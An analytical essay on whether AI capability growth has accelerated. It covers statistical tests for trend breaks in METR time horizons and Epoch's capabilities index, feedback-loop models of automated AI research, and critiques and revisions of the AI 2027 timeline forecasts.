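| Time from the last data point | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 20 | Exponential | Hyperbola with q = 5 |
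|---|---|---|---|
| 4 doublings before | 0.057 | 0.063 | 0.110 |
| 2 doublings before | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Last data point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 doublings after | 3.7 | 4 | 5.1 |
| 4 doublings after | 9.9 | 16 | 57 |
| 6 doublings after | 16 | 64 | 7,400 |
| 7.2 doublings after | 18 | 148 | infinite |

The highest curve is less than twice the lowest four doublings before the last point, but more than 400 times the lowest six doublings after it. The uncertainty in one METR estimate could hide the earlier gap. On a logarithmic scale, the curves have the same height and slope at the last point and differ only in how they bend. The effect of the bend grows at first with the square of the distance from that point, and on the hyperbola it later grows without limit.

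A longer record would help, because a bend too small to see over four doublings may be obvious over twelve. METR's chart covers about twelve doublings from GPT-2 to GPT-5, which is enough to rule out q = 1 but not large values of q. Some of the bend may also come from the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian stress that METR's horizon estimates don't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the trend to be exponential. But in the flat stretch they found between 2 and 30 minutes, a steady gain in ability can raise the horizon unusually fast. Leading models crossed that stretch between 2023 and late 2024, so someone fitting a curve to the chart could mistake the extra steepness for the start of an approach to an asymptote.

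## Testing whether a break in the trend is real

A trend can speed up without heading for infinity. On a scale where steady progress makes a straight line, such as ECI points or the logarithm of the time horizon, a trend break appears as a bend between two straight lines. Several analysts see such a bend in 2024. Noise can make the slopes of two halves of a series differ even when the underlying trend hasn't changed, so these analysts have to show that the bend is larger than chance would produce.

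### One line or two

The test compares two equations. A single line has the form y = a + bt, and two lines that meet at date τ have the form

y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − τ),

where c is the change in slope. The two lines can never fit worse than the single one, because setting c to zero gives the single line back. Statisticians therefore penalise extra parameters, usually with the Akaike or the Bayesian information criterion:

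AIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln n

Here RSS is the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data, n is the number of data points, and k is the number of parameters. A lower value is better. A bend adds two parameters, c and τ, so with 17 data points it has to reduce the first term by more than 4 to lower the AIC and by more than 5.7 to lower the BIC.

An analyst who chooses a break date before seeing the data can use an F-test instead, which economists call a Chow test. F is the improvement in fit divided by the noise that remains. With AI trends, nobody chooses a date beforehand, so a computer tries every date and keeps the one that fits best. The table shows how this search can go wrong. The true score rises by 6 points a quarter, and a coin toss adds 5 points for heads or subtracts 5 for tails.

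| Quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | H | H | T | H | T | T | T | H | T | H | H |
| Score | 5 | 11 | 7 | 23 | 19 | 25 | 31 | 47 | 43 | 59 | 65 |

The best single line has the correct slope of 6. The best pair of lines bends at quarter 5, with a slope of 4 before it and 8 after it, so the rate of progress seems to have doubled. Using two lines reduces the squared error from 273 to 160 and gives a better AIC, by 1.9, and a better BIC, by 1.1. The F statistic is 5.6. If someone had chosen quarter 5 in advance, the probability of a value that high without a real break would have been less than 5 percent.

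I picked these tosses because they give a false break, but they aren't unusual. If a computer tries every date, it will find a break this convincing in about one straight-line series in five. Each date is another chance for noise to look like a bend, so it is wrong to test the best-fitting date as if it were the only candidate.

The remedy is to compare the largest F with the largest F that noise alone would produce over the same search. Donald Andrews analysed this test for a single break in 1993, and Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks in 1998 (Boldea and Hall, 2025, *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*). For one coefficient that jumps at an unknown date in the middle 70 percent of a long series, F has to exceed about 8.7 instead of 3.8. For lines that must meet, as in the coin example, the threshold in a long series is lower, about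 6.8, because neighbouring dates give similar fits.

Bai and Perron's method tests no breaks against one, then one against two, and so on. Each added test raises the risk of a false alarm, so Boldea and Hall advise a 1 percent significance level for each test when an analyst allows up to five breaks. This keeps the overall risk at 5 percent or less. Analysts also exclude dates near either end, usually the first and last 15 percent of the series, because otherwise a segment could consist of one or two points. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) calls the excluded share the trimming parameter.

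The standard tables from Andrews and from Bai and Perron assume that the data have stable statistical properties. A steadily rising series violates this assumption, although *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) describes an extension to trends. Boldea and Hall recommend a bootstrap in any case. The analyst fits a single line to the data, randomly flips the signs of the gaps between the two, adds the gaps back to the line and searches this artificial series for its best break. Repeating this 400 or 1,000 times shows how large a break the search finds when there is none.

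### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI applied the two-line test to ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. Of the 149 models, 17 set a new record on release. Epoch tried 5,000 break dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the record dates, and 8 April 2024 fitted best. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it.

| | One line | Two lines |
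|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

Epoch converted the AIC gap into odds of 13.5 to 1 in favor of the two lines, and the BIC gap into a factor of 5.7. It found a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024 in METR's time horizons.

Both criteria treat the break date as one ordinary parameter, which is too lenient when the date was chosen by searching through thousands. The F statistic calculated from Epoch's published scores is about 10. If the date had been named in advance, noise would produce an F that large less than 1 percent of the time. Allowing for the search raises the figure to roughly 4 or 5 percent, so the break is only just significant at the usual 5 percent level.

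Even that assumes independent errors, which record-setting models don't have. Neighbouring models are scored on the same benchmarks, so a flaw in one benchmark moves several points together. A record also tends to be partly due to luck, and it stands until another model beats it. In Epoch's two-line fit, the correlation between one model's error and the next is about 0.2, which is modest but enough to widen the uncertainty by perhaps a quarter and make the break no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

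Epoch also drew 2,000 random samples of the record-setters, allowing repeats. The two lines fit better by the AIC in 90 percent of the samples and by the BIC in about 80 percent, so the result doesn't depend on one or two models. Unlike Boldea and Hall's bootstrap, this resampling doesn't measure how often a straight trend would produce such a bend. It also favors the more flexible curve, because repeated points are counted as new evidence.

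Only six of the 17 records came before the break, and four of those date from December 2021 to March 2022, when benchmark results were scarce. GPT-3.5's 90 percent interval, for example, runs from 104 to 122 points. Epoch AI advises caution with anything before 2023. The record then rose by less than 1.5 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, so the slow period after 2022 was a stall. Some of the faster growth that followed was therefore catching up, as with METR's horizons.

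The size and the date of the break are both uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent interval for the speedup runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the one for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The whole range for the date comes before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. That seems to clear reasoning models of responsibility, but the result depends on a detail of the method. Epoch's lines have to meet, so the fit can't include a sudden jump. If the record jumps by J points at date T and then grows faster, the old and new lines cross at

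T − J/(new slope − old slope),

which is earlier than T. With Epoch's slopes, a jump of about 3 points in September would put the crossing in April. The record did rise by 4 points when o1-mini came out.

Later data give better evidence that the faster pace was not a fluke. Extended to September 2026, nine months after its last data point, Epoch's steeper line reaches between 166 and 167 points, while its single line reaches 159. Epoch's score for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, was 167. Epoch revises the index slightly between editions, but the single line missed by about eight points. A gently bending curve might have predicted the score as well as the two lines did.

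### How quickly a doubling would show

Ho and colleagues asked how soon their method could detect a future acceleration. They simulated benchmarks that get harder at a steady rate and models whose true capability suddenly starts to grow two, four or eight times as fast, then generated benchmark scores with random noise. They estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone and searched for the best breakpoint. They counted the acceleration as detected if the slope after that point exceeded the slope before it by a chosen factor.

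At the baseline noise level, detecting a doubling of the pace took two to three months when all models sped up. Faster acceleration hardly shortened that time. Noise mattered much more, and raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27 percent faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

This speed came with many false alarms. In simulated worlds with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38 percent of the time on average, with a range of 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of observation. If a doubling had a 10 percent chance of occurring during the observation period and the method never missed one, an alarm would be correct only 23 percent of the time. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to prompt further investigation, in combination with other evidence.

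On the real data available in late 2025, the method put a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the threshold of 2, so the method would not have flagged the best-known acceleration in the record. Epoch used the same kind of index and many of the same scores, so this result does not independently confirm Epoch's.

### Predicting models the curve has not seen

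In April 2026, Epoch AI published a broader study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which used out-of-sample tests instead of penalties. It covered four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon, a mathematics measure, and a measure based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch built the mathematics measure from problems ranging widely in difficulty, from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark to FrontierMath.

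Epoch prepared each data set in four ways:

- the models that set a record on release
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- the same daily series with a sloping line between records instead of steps

The last of these guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. Epoch fitted eight curves to every version. They are listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

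| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Joined lines | one line or two, whichever has the lower BIC |
| Line with a logarithmic bend | a + t(b + c · ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

METR's horizons were already in logarithms, so a straight line in this table means exponential growth in minutes, and an exponential curve means the double exponential growth that METR had considered.

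For the ECI, Epoch first fitted all eight curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores of later models. It then added one more model, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. The starting dates for the other measures were between January 2024 and January 2025. Epoch decided in advance to rank the curves by their typical error over the next six months. A curve that bends to follow noise predicts badly, so this method needs no separate penalty for extra parameters.

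To test how robust the rankings were, Epoch dropped one observation at a time or, for the daily series, a tenth of the days. It counted a curve among the best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5 percent of these trials. Epoch describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal significance test.

Progress on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index clearly sped up compared with a single line from 2023 onward. Across these three measures, separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves that bend upward also did well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. For WeirdML, the single line predicted best.

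This is stronger evidence than the April 2024 break alone, because it tests a curve on results that weren't used to fit it. However, although Epoch fitted the curve only to earlier data, it chose to give reasoning models a separate line after everyone knew they had done well. Nobody could have fitted that line before September 2024, so the split could be tested over only a short period. The six-month test periods also overlap heavily, and a handful of strong models in 2025 affected many of them.

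Epoch stresses that the measures lean toward mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes them easy targets for reinforcement learning, and companies have deliberately worked on them. Progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work whose quality is harder to judge. The test found no break in WeirdML scores, which is consistent with this possibility, although WeirdML also involves code. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a set-up that recent training has not focused on. However, it has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a real break.

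Even the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is blurred. Over the same few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power per question and trained them to reason at length. Models without long reasoning also improved quickly. Their best score on the ECI rose by less than 1 point between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, but by more than 10 in the following year, when GPT-4.5 came out. On METR's original tasks, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview, a reasoning model.

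### Lewis's explanation: the tests changed

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that the 2024 bends in the ECI and in METR's horizons may instead come from a change in the tests at about the same time as the change in the models.

A test discriminates sharply if a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score. Tests made up of long tasks tend to do this, because a model has to get many steps right in a row. If it completes each step 90 percent of the time, it finishes a 20-step task 12 percent of the time. If it improves to 95 percent per step, its success rate rises by only 5 points on a single-step task but by 24 points, to 36 percent, on the 20-step task.

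METR's suite has two main sets of tasks. SWAA contains single actions that take people seconds, and makes up roughly the easiest quarter of the suite. HCAST contains longer software tasks and makes up most of the rest. Lewis plotted the share of tasks solved against time and found that the line bends at about 25 percent, close to where models finish the SWAA tasks and start solving HCAST ones. If HCAST separates stronger models from weaker ones more sharply than SWAA does, models that improve at a constant rate will appear to speed up when they move from SWAA to HCAST. METR's original study gives this some support, since the trend was steeper on HCAST tasks alone than on the whole suite.

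For the ECI, Lewis points out that many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems. By his calculation, they separate stronger models from weaker ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do, or about twice as sharply without Epoch's penalty on extreme values. The index should allow for this, because it estimates a separate slope for each benchmark. But it also assumes that all benchmarks have the same curve shape and measure the same ability. If the new ones favor the skills of reasoning models, the index's measure of "general capability" gradually shifts toward those skills, and reasoning models rise faster on the scale. In that case, the ECI and METR's horizons would not confirm each other, because both would reflect a shift toward testing reasoning models on reasoning tasks.

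WeirdML fits this account well. It is a single benchmark that discriminates less sharply, so its trend should not bend, and it doesn't. Lewis also thinks the mathematics index bends less than the ECI. Its one source from before 2024, the MATH problems, discriminates 30 to 40 percent less sharply than the newer ones, so he suggests a smaller change in the tests may have produced a smaller bend. He admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

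The results for WeirdML fit Epoch's account about equally well, since reinforcement learning had not targeted that kind of test. The fast progress of models such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet counts against the idea that long reasoning alone caused the whole acceleration. But it doesn't settle the matter either, because sharper tests and better training methods would each make every kind of model seem to accelerate.

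Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in METR's difficulty curve, which leading models had crossed by late 2024. This suggests that METR's break is at least partly artificial. But the flat stretch would cause only a temporary burst, and growth stayed fast afterwards. On the original tasks, the horizon rose from 30 minutes in October 2024 to 289 in November 2025, doubling about every four months. This continued growth doesn't rule out Lewis's version, which predicts a lasting change because the models have been working mainly on HCAST tasks ever since. Similarly, the success of the ECI's steeper line in 2026 shows that the faster measured pace continued, but the measuring instrument may still be the cause.

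Lewis calls his case "far from conclusive". Either a change in the benchmarks or a real acceleration that happened while they were changing would explain the bends. The bends may also look less sharp on older benchmarks only because recent models score close to 100 percent on them, which leaves little information about the slopes. His dividing line at the start of 2024 is crude, and he had to look up some of the benchmarks' release dates himself.

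Lewis thanks Jean-Stanislas Denain, one of Ho's co-authors, for commenting on a draft, but says this doesn't imply agreement. No commenter on the post identifies themselves as replying for Epoch or METR. One commenter writes that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis, but that appears to refer to his general warning about the scales rather than his explanation of 2024.

Refitting the ECI separately with benchmarks from before and after 2024 would help test Lewis's explanation, but he did not try this. If the bend appeared with the older benchmarks alone, his explanation would be much weaker. If it disappeared, the result would be ambiguous, because a real bend is harder to detect with fewer data. A better test would give models from every year since 2022 the same broad set of questions, chosen to distinguish between models about equally well at every level of difficulty.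 A bend on this test would be very unlikely to come from a change of benchmarks. Many older models with open weights are still available. The set should include work that a computer can't mark automatically, to show whether the acceleration extends beyond mathematics and code.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

In 2026, Anthropic began using a break test in its safety assessments. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's evaluations, introduces a "slope ratio" meant to show whether the company's progress is speeding up. Anthropic calculates a private version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It takes the highest score for each of its own models, leaves out models that did not set a company record, and fits one line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it. The ratio is the later slope divided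 by the earlier one.

Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the point where the trend breaks. An independent summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, lists the slopes used to calculate each ratio.

| Break at | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

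The earlier slope is almost the same in every row, so the ratio depends on a few recent models. With the break at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview alone determines the later slope. If the company had taken twice as long to release it, the same score would have given about half the slope. Econometricians use trimming to exclude breaks this close to the end of the data.

Anthropic acknowledges that the error bars are large. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could raise or lower its score. To check the result, Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models. It also repeated the calculation for each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out.

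Anthropic concludes that its progress sped up leading up to Mythos Preview, but it doesn't know whether the faster pace will last. It also denies that AI assistance had doubled the pace of progress. It attributes the gains it could identify to human researchers, who it says had little help from the weaker models available at the time. The public can't check this because Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish, though it gave more of them to external reviewers.

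Anthropic's next models did little to settle whether the bend would last. Claude Opus 4.7 landed about one point above the trend from before Mythos Preview, compared with nearly six points for Mythos Preview itself. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) says that this model also doesn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Neither model changes the slope ratio, because the method counts only models that set records. The ratio therefore can't show a return to the old trend until a new record arrives, however many models land on the old line in the meantime.

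### A second break in 2026?

The ECI shows no second break so far. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the record rose by 17 points, or about 16 a year, close to the 15.5 a year that Epoch found after April 2024. If the pace had doubled again at the start of 2026, the record would have reached about 177 in September, ten points above Astra's score. Anthropic's bend evidently did not extend to the industry, perhaps because one company's models can improve quickly while the record stays on trend.

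A recent doubling in the rate of improvement would be much harder to detect. If it had begun in July 2026, the record ECI score in September would have been less than three points higher than on the existing trend, and a single score is uncertain by about that much. METR's time horizons can't be used to check, because its tasks are now too easy to measure the best models.

Tests of hacking ability give more reason to suspect a change. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported recent results above its earlier trend but said it was too early to call this a new trend. That caution seems right, because reinforcement learning should help most in narrow fields like cybersecurity, where programs can check success automatically.

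AISI's series is also one of many people now watch. If analysts test ten independent, perfectly steady trends for a break at the 5 percent level, they have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one false break. A break in the cyber results would be more convincing if later models stayed on the steeper line, as they did on the ECI after 2024.

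## What would have to happen for growth to become vertical

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, fits two three-parameter curves to METR's time horizons about equally well. On the first curve, each doubling of the horizon takes about 8 percent less time than the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite before 2030. On the second, the growth rate rises steadily, and the horizon is a few months in 2030.

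We can't tell from the data which of these curves is right, so anyone who expects the first needs a reason for doublings to keep getting shorter. The usual reason is a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Such a loop might raise the pace of progress a little, a lot or without limit, depending on how strong it is and how long each round takes.

### How strong the feedback must be

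The standard model of the loop is

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is the capability of the best AI, k is a constant and r measures how strongly progress depends on the capability already reached. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the speed, and growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, A follows a hyperbola. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

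| r | Growth | Each doubling, compared with the last | Asymptote if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | quadratic | 41% longer | none |
| 0.99 | just slower than exponential | 0.7% longer | none |
| 1 | exponential | the same | none |
| 1.01 | hyperbolic | 0.7% shorter | after 145 years |
| 1.15 | hyperbolic | 10% shorter | after 10 years |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 50% shorter | after 2 years |

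Nobody can measure r well enough to tell 0.99 from 1.01. This hardly matters for a forecast covering the next decade, because the growth curves for those two values stay close together for many doublings. An early asymptote requires r to be well above 1.

### Harder ideas, more researchers

The easiest discoveries usually come first, which pulls r down. The economist Charles Jones captured this in a model of research in 1995:

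dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β).

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is positive, because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential.

AI could change this, because an improvement in AI can also add researchers. Ord shows how this works when A measures efficiency, meaning the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run. With C for the amount of computing power, L equals C · A, and the equation becomes

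dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β).

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. So r is 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. The loop resembles Kremer's, with software in place of population. It describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

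But research also needs computing power for experiments, and better software doesn't create more chips. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 model for the research organisation Forethought therefore treats labour and experiments as separate inputs. It holds computing power constant and lets AI labour grow in proportion to software quality.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has a similar equation and puts numbers on it. Its author, Thomas Kwa, writes

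dS/dt = L^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β),

where S is software efficiency and L is research labour, including the effect of automation. His ranges, which he describes as basically educated guesses, imply an α between 0.10 and 0.35 and put β between 0.3 and 1.

Kwa's model never automates all research, but his ranges imply values of r for the case where AI automates all of it. With a constant supply of chips, labour would grow in proportion to S, so r would be 1 + α − β, which is between 0.1 and 1.05. It exceeds 1 only if α is near the top of its range and β near the bottom. If better software also proportionally reduced the compute needed for every experiment, r would be 1 + α + ζ − β, which is between 0.8 and 1.7 with Kwa's ranges. Whether software alone could produce a vertical takeoff therefore depends heavily on how much AI researchers could increase what they learn from the same chips.

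The supply of chips could also grow as part of the loop. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors in which progress in one makes the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In their model, the two effects reinforce each other and can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, producing super-exponential growth.

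### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all super-exponential growth ends in an asymptote. Ord argues that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He replaces kA^r with a general function f(A), which gives the speed of progress at each level of capability. Gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so reaching infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), with the integral running from the starting level to infinity.

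If f is always positive, capability has a vertical asymptote only if this integral is finite. For A^r, it is finite whenever r is above 1. For f(A) = A log A, where the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A, the integral is infinite. Capability then follows a double exponential, which is finite at every date. With natural logarithms and a starting level of 2.7, A reaches about 22,000 after 2.3 units of time, 10^43 after 4.6 and 10^434 after 6.9.

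Ord suggests how such a function could arise. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and sharing results makes each of them slightly more productive, in proportion to the logarithm of A. He admits that in this type of model the gap between exponential growth and an asymptote is narrow. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1, even 1.01, makes the integral finite again. Still, if an AI measure grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would never reach infinity.

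The choice of scale matters less for an asymptote than for super-exponential growth. If a quantity becomes infinite, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. But an asymptote can disappear when the same progress is measured on a scale with a ceiling. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before making a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system's reliability reaches 100 percent. Perfect reliability is impressive, but it is not infinite ability, and Ord thinks METR's time horizon has the same weakness.

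The integral also covers every level of capability up to infinity, but researchers can measure f only over the range that AI has reached. An r above 1 in that range is evidence for an explosion. But without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve, it can't confirm one, and an r below 1 can't rule one out.

### The time each round takes

Ord's more important objection is that research feeds back into itself in rounds rather than continuously. A company has to run experiments, train a model and put it to work before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

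If each round of improvement takes a fixed time, growth cannot reach a vertical asymptote, however large the improvement per round, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date. Suppose capability A starts at 1 and each round adds A². Capability is 2 after one round, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five. If each round takes six months, this growth takes two and a half years, and capability is finite at every step. By contrast, the continuous equation dA/dt = A², with one round as the unit of time, reaches infinity at the end of the first round.

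For growth to become vertical, the time each round of improvement takes has to shrink toward zero so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. The gains can be small and even shrink from round to round, as long as they add up without limit. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985. If AI took over the work of doubling computer speeds, each doubling would also speed up the AI doing the work. The first doubling might take two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

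Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, improving the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines can take decades. An AI system could repeat the fastest of these loops many times, but Ord expects them to stop producing improvements if the slower parts of the system stay the same. Developers overlap the loops, which makes progress smoother and may leave a company without one clear generation time, but each loop still takes a minimum amount of time.

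If every round improves capability by the same factor, Ord expects an explosion to start with exponential growth at the speed of human research, become super-exponential while automation shortens the rounds, return to exponential growth at machine speed, and finally level off. He suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times. He also warns that progress could be dangerous without a vertical asymptote, since AI that made research only ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year.

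### The shrinking doublings of AI 2027

The best-known forecast to include shrinking doubling times is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of the supporting models extended METR's time horizons until they were long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches a company's best engineer at every coding task and is much faster and cheaper. The model started in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent reliability and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. On its super-exponential curve, which had a weight of 45 percent, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before.

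If the first doubling takes a time T₁ and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, the total is

T₁ + dT₁ + d²T₁ + … = T₁/(1 − d).

With T₁ at 4.5 months and d at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The model also had a separate adjustment for AI's help with research, and titotal pointed out that this made even the curve labelled exponential grow super-exponentially.

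The authors gave four reasons for the shrinking doubling times. The gap between finishing and releasing models was closing, recent progress had been unusually fast, longer tasks might need few additional skills, and a general AI should eventually have an infinite horizon. titotal replied that the closing release gap is evidence against shrinking doubling times, because it makes past progress look faster. The recent speedup could be a faster exponential or a temporary burst. Longer tasks can also take more skill. An amateur can sometimes finish a week-long project by following tutorials, but a year-long one needs an experienced professional, and AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

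titotal also noticed that the starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula for the asymptote. A model that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same date as one that began with 15 minutes.

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded several mistakes and withdrew the argument about release gaps. One bug had moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. With co-author Eli Lifland's settings, the model's median date moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after all the corrections. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent.

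The group stood by the idea of shrinking doubling times, however, and now thought it deserved more weight than before. It replied to the nanosecond objection that doubling times should depend on how capable the AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This makes the argument consistent. Under the 10 percent rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would be about 36 doublings behind one with a horizon of 15 minutes, and would take about 160 years to catch up.

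The group relied mainly on METR's argument that a general AI would have an infinite horizon, and on the idea that all long tasks depend on the same few skills. Someone on a year-long project repeatedly plans, divides up the work and corrects mistakes, so an AI that improves at these skills might go from one-year to two-year tasks quite easily. This is plausible, but it doesn't imply that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, starting from the first. Lifland tried to estimate the ratio d from his own coding experience, without first calculating what his answers implied. He got about 0.93 by comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks, and 0.7 by comparing weeks with years. If the first doubling takes four months, the asymptote is 57 months away at 0.93 but only 13 at 0.7.

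Even if the rule is right, it may not hold all the way to the asymptote. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10 percent shorter, the asymptote comes after 40 months. But suppose no doubling can take less than half a month. The twentieth doubling ends after about 35 months, and from then on every doubling takes half a month, so growth is exponential. The table shows the effect of different minimum doubling times.

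| Shortest possible doubling | When growth becomes exponential | Growth by month 40 |
|---|---|---|
| none | never | infinite |
| half a month | after 20 doublings, month 35 | about 890 million times |
| one month | after 14 doublings, month 31 | about 9 million times |
| three months | after 3 doublings, month 11 | about 6,700 times |
| four months | from the start | about 1,000 times |

If each generation takes at least half a month, a horizon that began at one hour would pass a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work, by month 35. If each takes at least three months, growth is much closer to a plain exponential. A minimum generation time rules out a vertical asymptote, but it sets a minimum doubling time only if the improvement per generation is also limited.

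### From task length to coding speed

The AI Futures Project replaced the original model with the *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The new model puts the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it assumes less help from AI before that point. Successive doublings of the horizon still shrink, but in the effective compute they require instead of the time they take. With the median d of 0.92, each doubling requires 8 percent fewer orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute than the last, so its date also depends on how fast computing power and algorithms improve.

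The forecast is still very sensitive to d. METR's Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the date of an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2049. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

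In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It also noted that people disagree strongly about how far the horizon's growth will depart from an exponential. It now prefers to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simple version of this forecast, the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months.

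| Uplift today | Doubling time | Time until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | 44 months |
| 2 (his median) | 5 months | 21 months |
| 4 (survey of Anthropic staff) | 3.5 months | 9 months |

Counting from August 2026, these dates run from mid-2027 to spring 2030, and none of them requires the doubling time to shrink. The trend is shaky, though, because the doubling time of 3.5 months comes from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much Claude helped them. The earlier survey reported a median of 1.25 among selected heavy users and the later one a geometric mean of 4, so the figures aren't fully comparable.

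The group gets similar dates for an automated coder from time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue. This agreement makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same forecasters chose the settings for all three methods, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favored their existing views.

The updated model also now simulates the training run that a developer needs to turn better software into a better AI, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Another forecaster, Brendan Halstead, allows for steps that the model leaves out. In a quarter of his simulations, he requires at least six months between an automated coder and an AI that matches the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

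### Is the loop strong enough yet?

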